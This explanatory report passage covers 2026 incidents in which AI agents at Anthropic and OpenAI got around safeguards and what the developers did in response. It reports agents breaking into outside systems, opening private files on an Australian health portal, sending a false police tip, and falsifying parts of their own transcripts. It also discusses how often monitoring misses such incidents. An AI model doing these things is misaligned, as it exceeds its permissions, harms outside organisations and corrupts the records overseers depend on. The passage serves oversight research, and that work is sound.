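The automatic pause addresses the delay on 20 September if it works when needed. The automatic stop that day did not. The dissenting report might have exposed the false assumption about internet access. A veto may also suit people better than an approval prompt, because reviewers make a few large decisions instead of hundreds of small ones. However, all the reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model, and OpenAI's guidelines do not bind other developers.

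By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also commits it to training frontier models without live internet access, and describes using its strongest models to keep testing whether they can get out. InfoCom reports that OpenAI also proposed that every company should show it has adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to cross an agreed capability level. OpenAI left open who would enforce this and what role governments would have.

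Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of the three incidents. It later cut live internet access for those and some other high-risk evaluations, and in October extended the restriction to all internal evaluations. The restriction will last until Anthropic establishes that its monitoring and safeguards are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* adds that the company has dropped some public tests or moved them offline.

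Cutting web access is a strong safeguard because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But it makes tests less realistic, and it doesn't cover customers' agents, which still use the web. In its report, Anthropic announced no change to web access in its products. The company delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, but says it decided this independently of any incident.

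### How often it happens, and how much goes unnoticed

Case reports are good evidence that something can happen and often show which safeguard was missing, but they don't reliably show how often it happens, because the rate depends on what one counts. Anthropic's July disclosure involved six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed, or about one in 23,500. In September it added one more run and widened its search to 481 million records of model activity, which makes the rate about one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because most of the added records came from activity in which a break-in was much less likely, not because the models had become safer.

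A company that wants to know how its own agent will behave would need a rate based on runs with similar tasks, permissions and safeguards, which neither figure provides. The rate could be far higher than one in 23,500 among runs in which a model has a live connection, instructions to attack something and no classifiers.

Searches also miss cases. Anthropic's first scan overlooked a set of transcripts that included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The wider scan found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. But if a scan has a probability *d* of finding each incident, independently, its chance of finding all four is *d*⁴. Setting that at 5% gives

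*d*⁴ = 0.05, so *d* ≈ 47%.

The scan found all four known incidents, but it could still miss about half of all incidents. It could miss even more, since Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the scan.

Many incidents became known late. In one, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal and opened private files. Australian authorities said the files contained no personal data. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI noticed the access almost two months later and told the Australian government a month after that.

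| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Earliest of the three break-ins disclosed in July | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 |
| Access to the Australian portal | 18 June 2026 | 11 August 2026 |
| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 |
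| Chatbot contact during training | 20 September 2026 | About 15 minutes later |

The shortest delay is for the run that OpenAI was monitoring as it happened. The table can't show a typical delay because it leaves out incidents that nobody has noticed yet.

Victims don't reliably notice. Hugging Face detected the attack without being told, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the incidents affecting them. OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations about agents that got around security controls or had other unwanted effects, and expects its review to take months. It also found that its monitoring had rated some cases as less serious than they were. In some, staff saw that the agent had not obtained the information it was looking for and assumed that its attempt to reach the outside had failed, but its request had gone out.

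All of these discoveries depended on stored records. Anthropic and OpenAI keep millions of transcripts and have staff to search them, which is partly why so many of the known cases are theirs. A small company might never learn that its agent had submitted a form if the agent left no log.

Records can also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. The researchers focused on one week, covered about 1,300 transcripts, and had AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, do much of the reading. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

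Knowing what an agent did is also not enough to explain why it did it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, whether the developer's remedies address that cause, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single cause. METR has begun its own investigation of Anthropic's four incidents, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks.

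A company could estimate how many incidents it misses by planting fake, harmless ones in its agents' records. Suppose it plants 100 and its monitors catch 60. If the monitors also catch 12 real incidents, the true number is probably about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20, so about 8 went undetected. The estimate works only if the fake incidents are as hard to spot as real ones, and the company would have to invent them without having seen the kind it misses.
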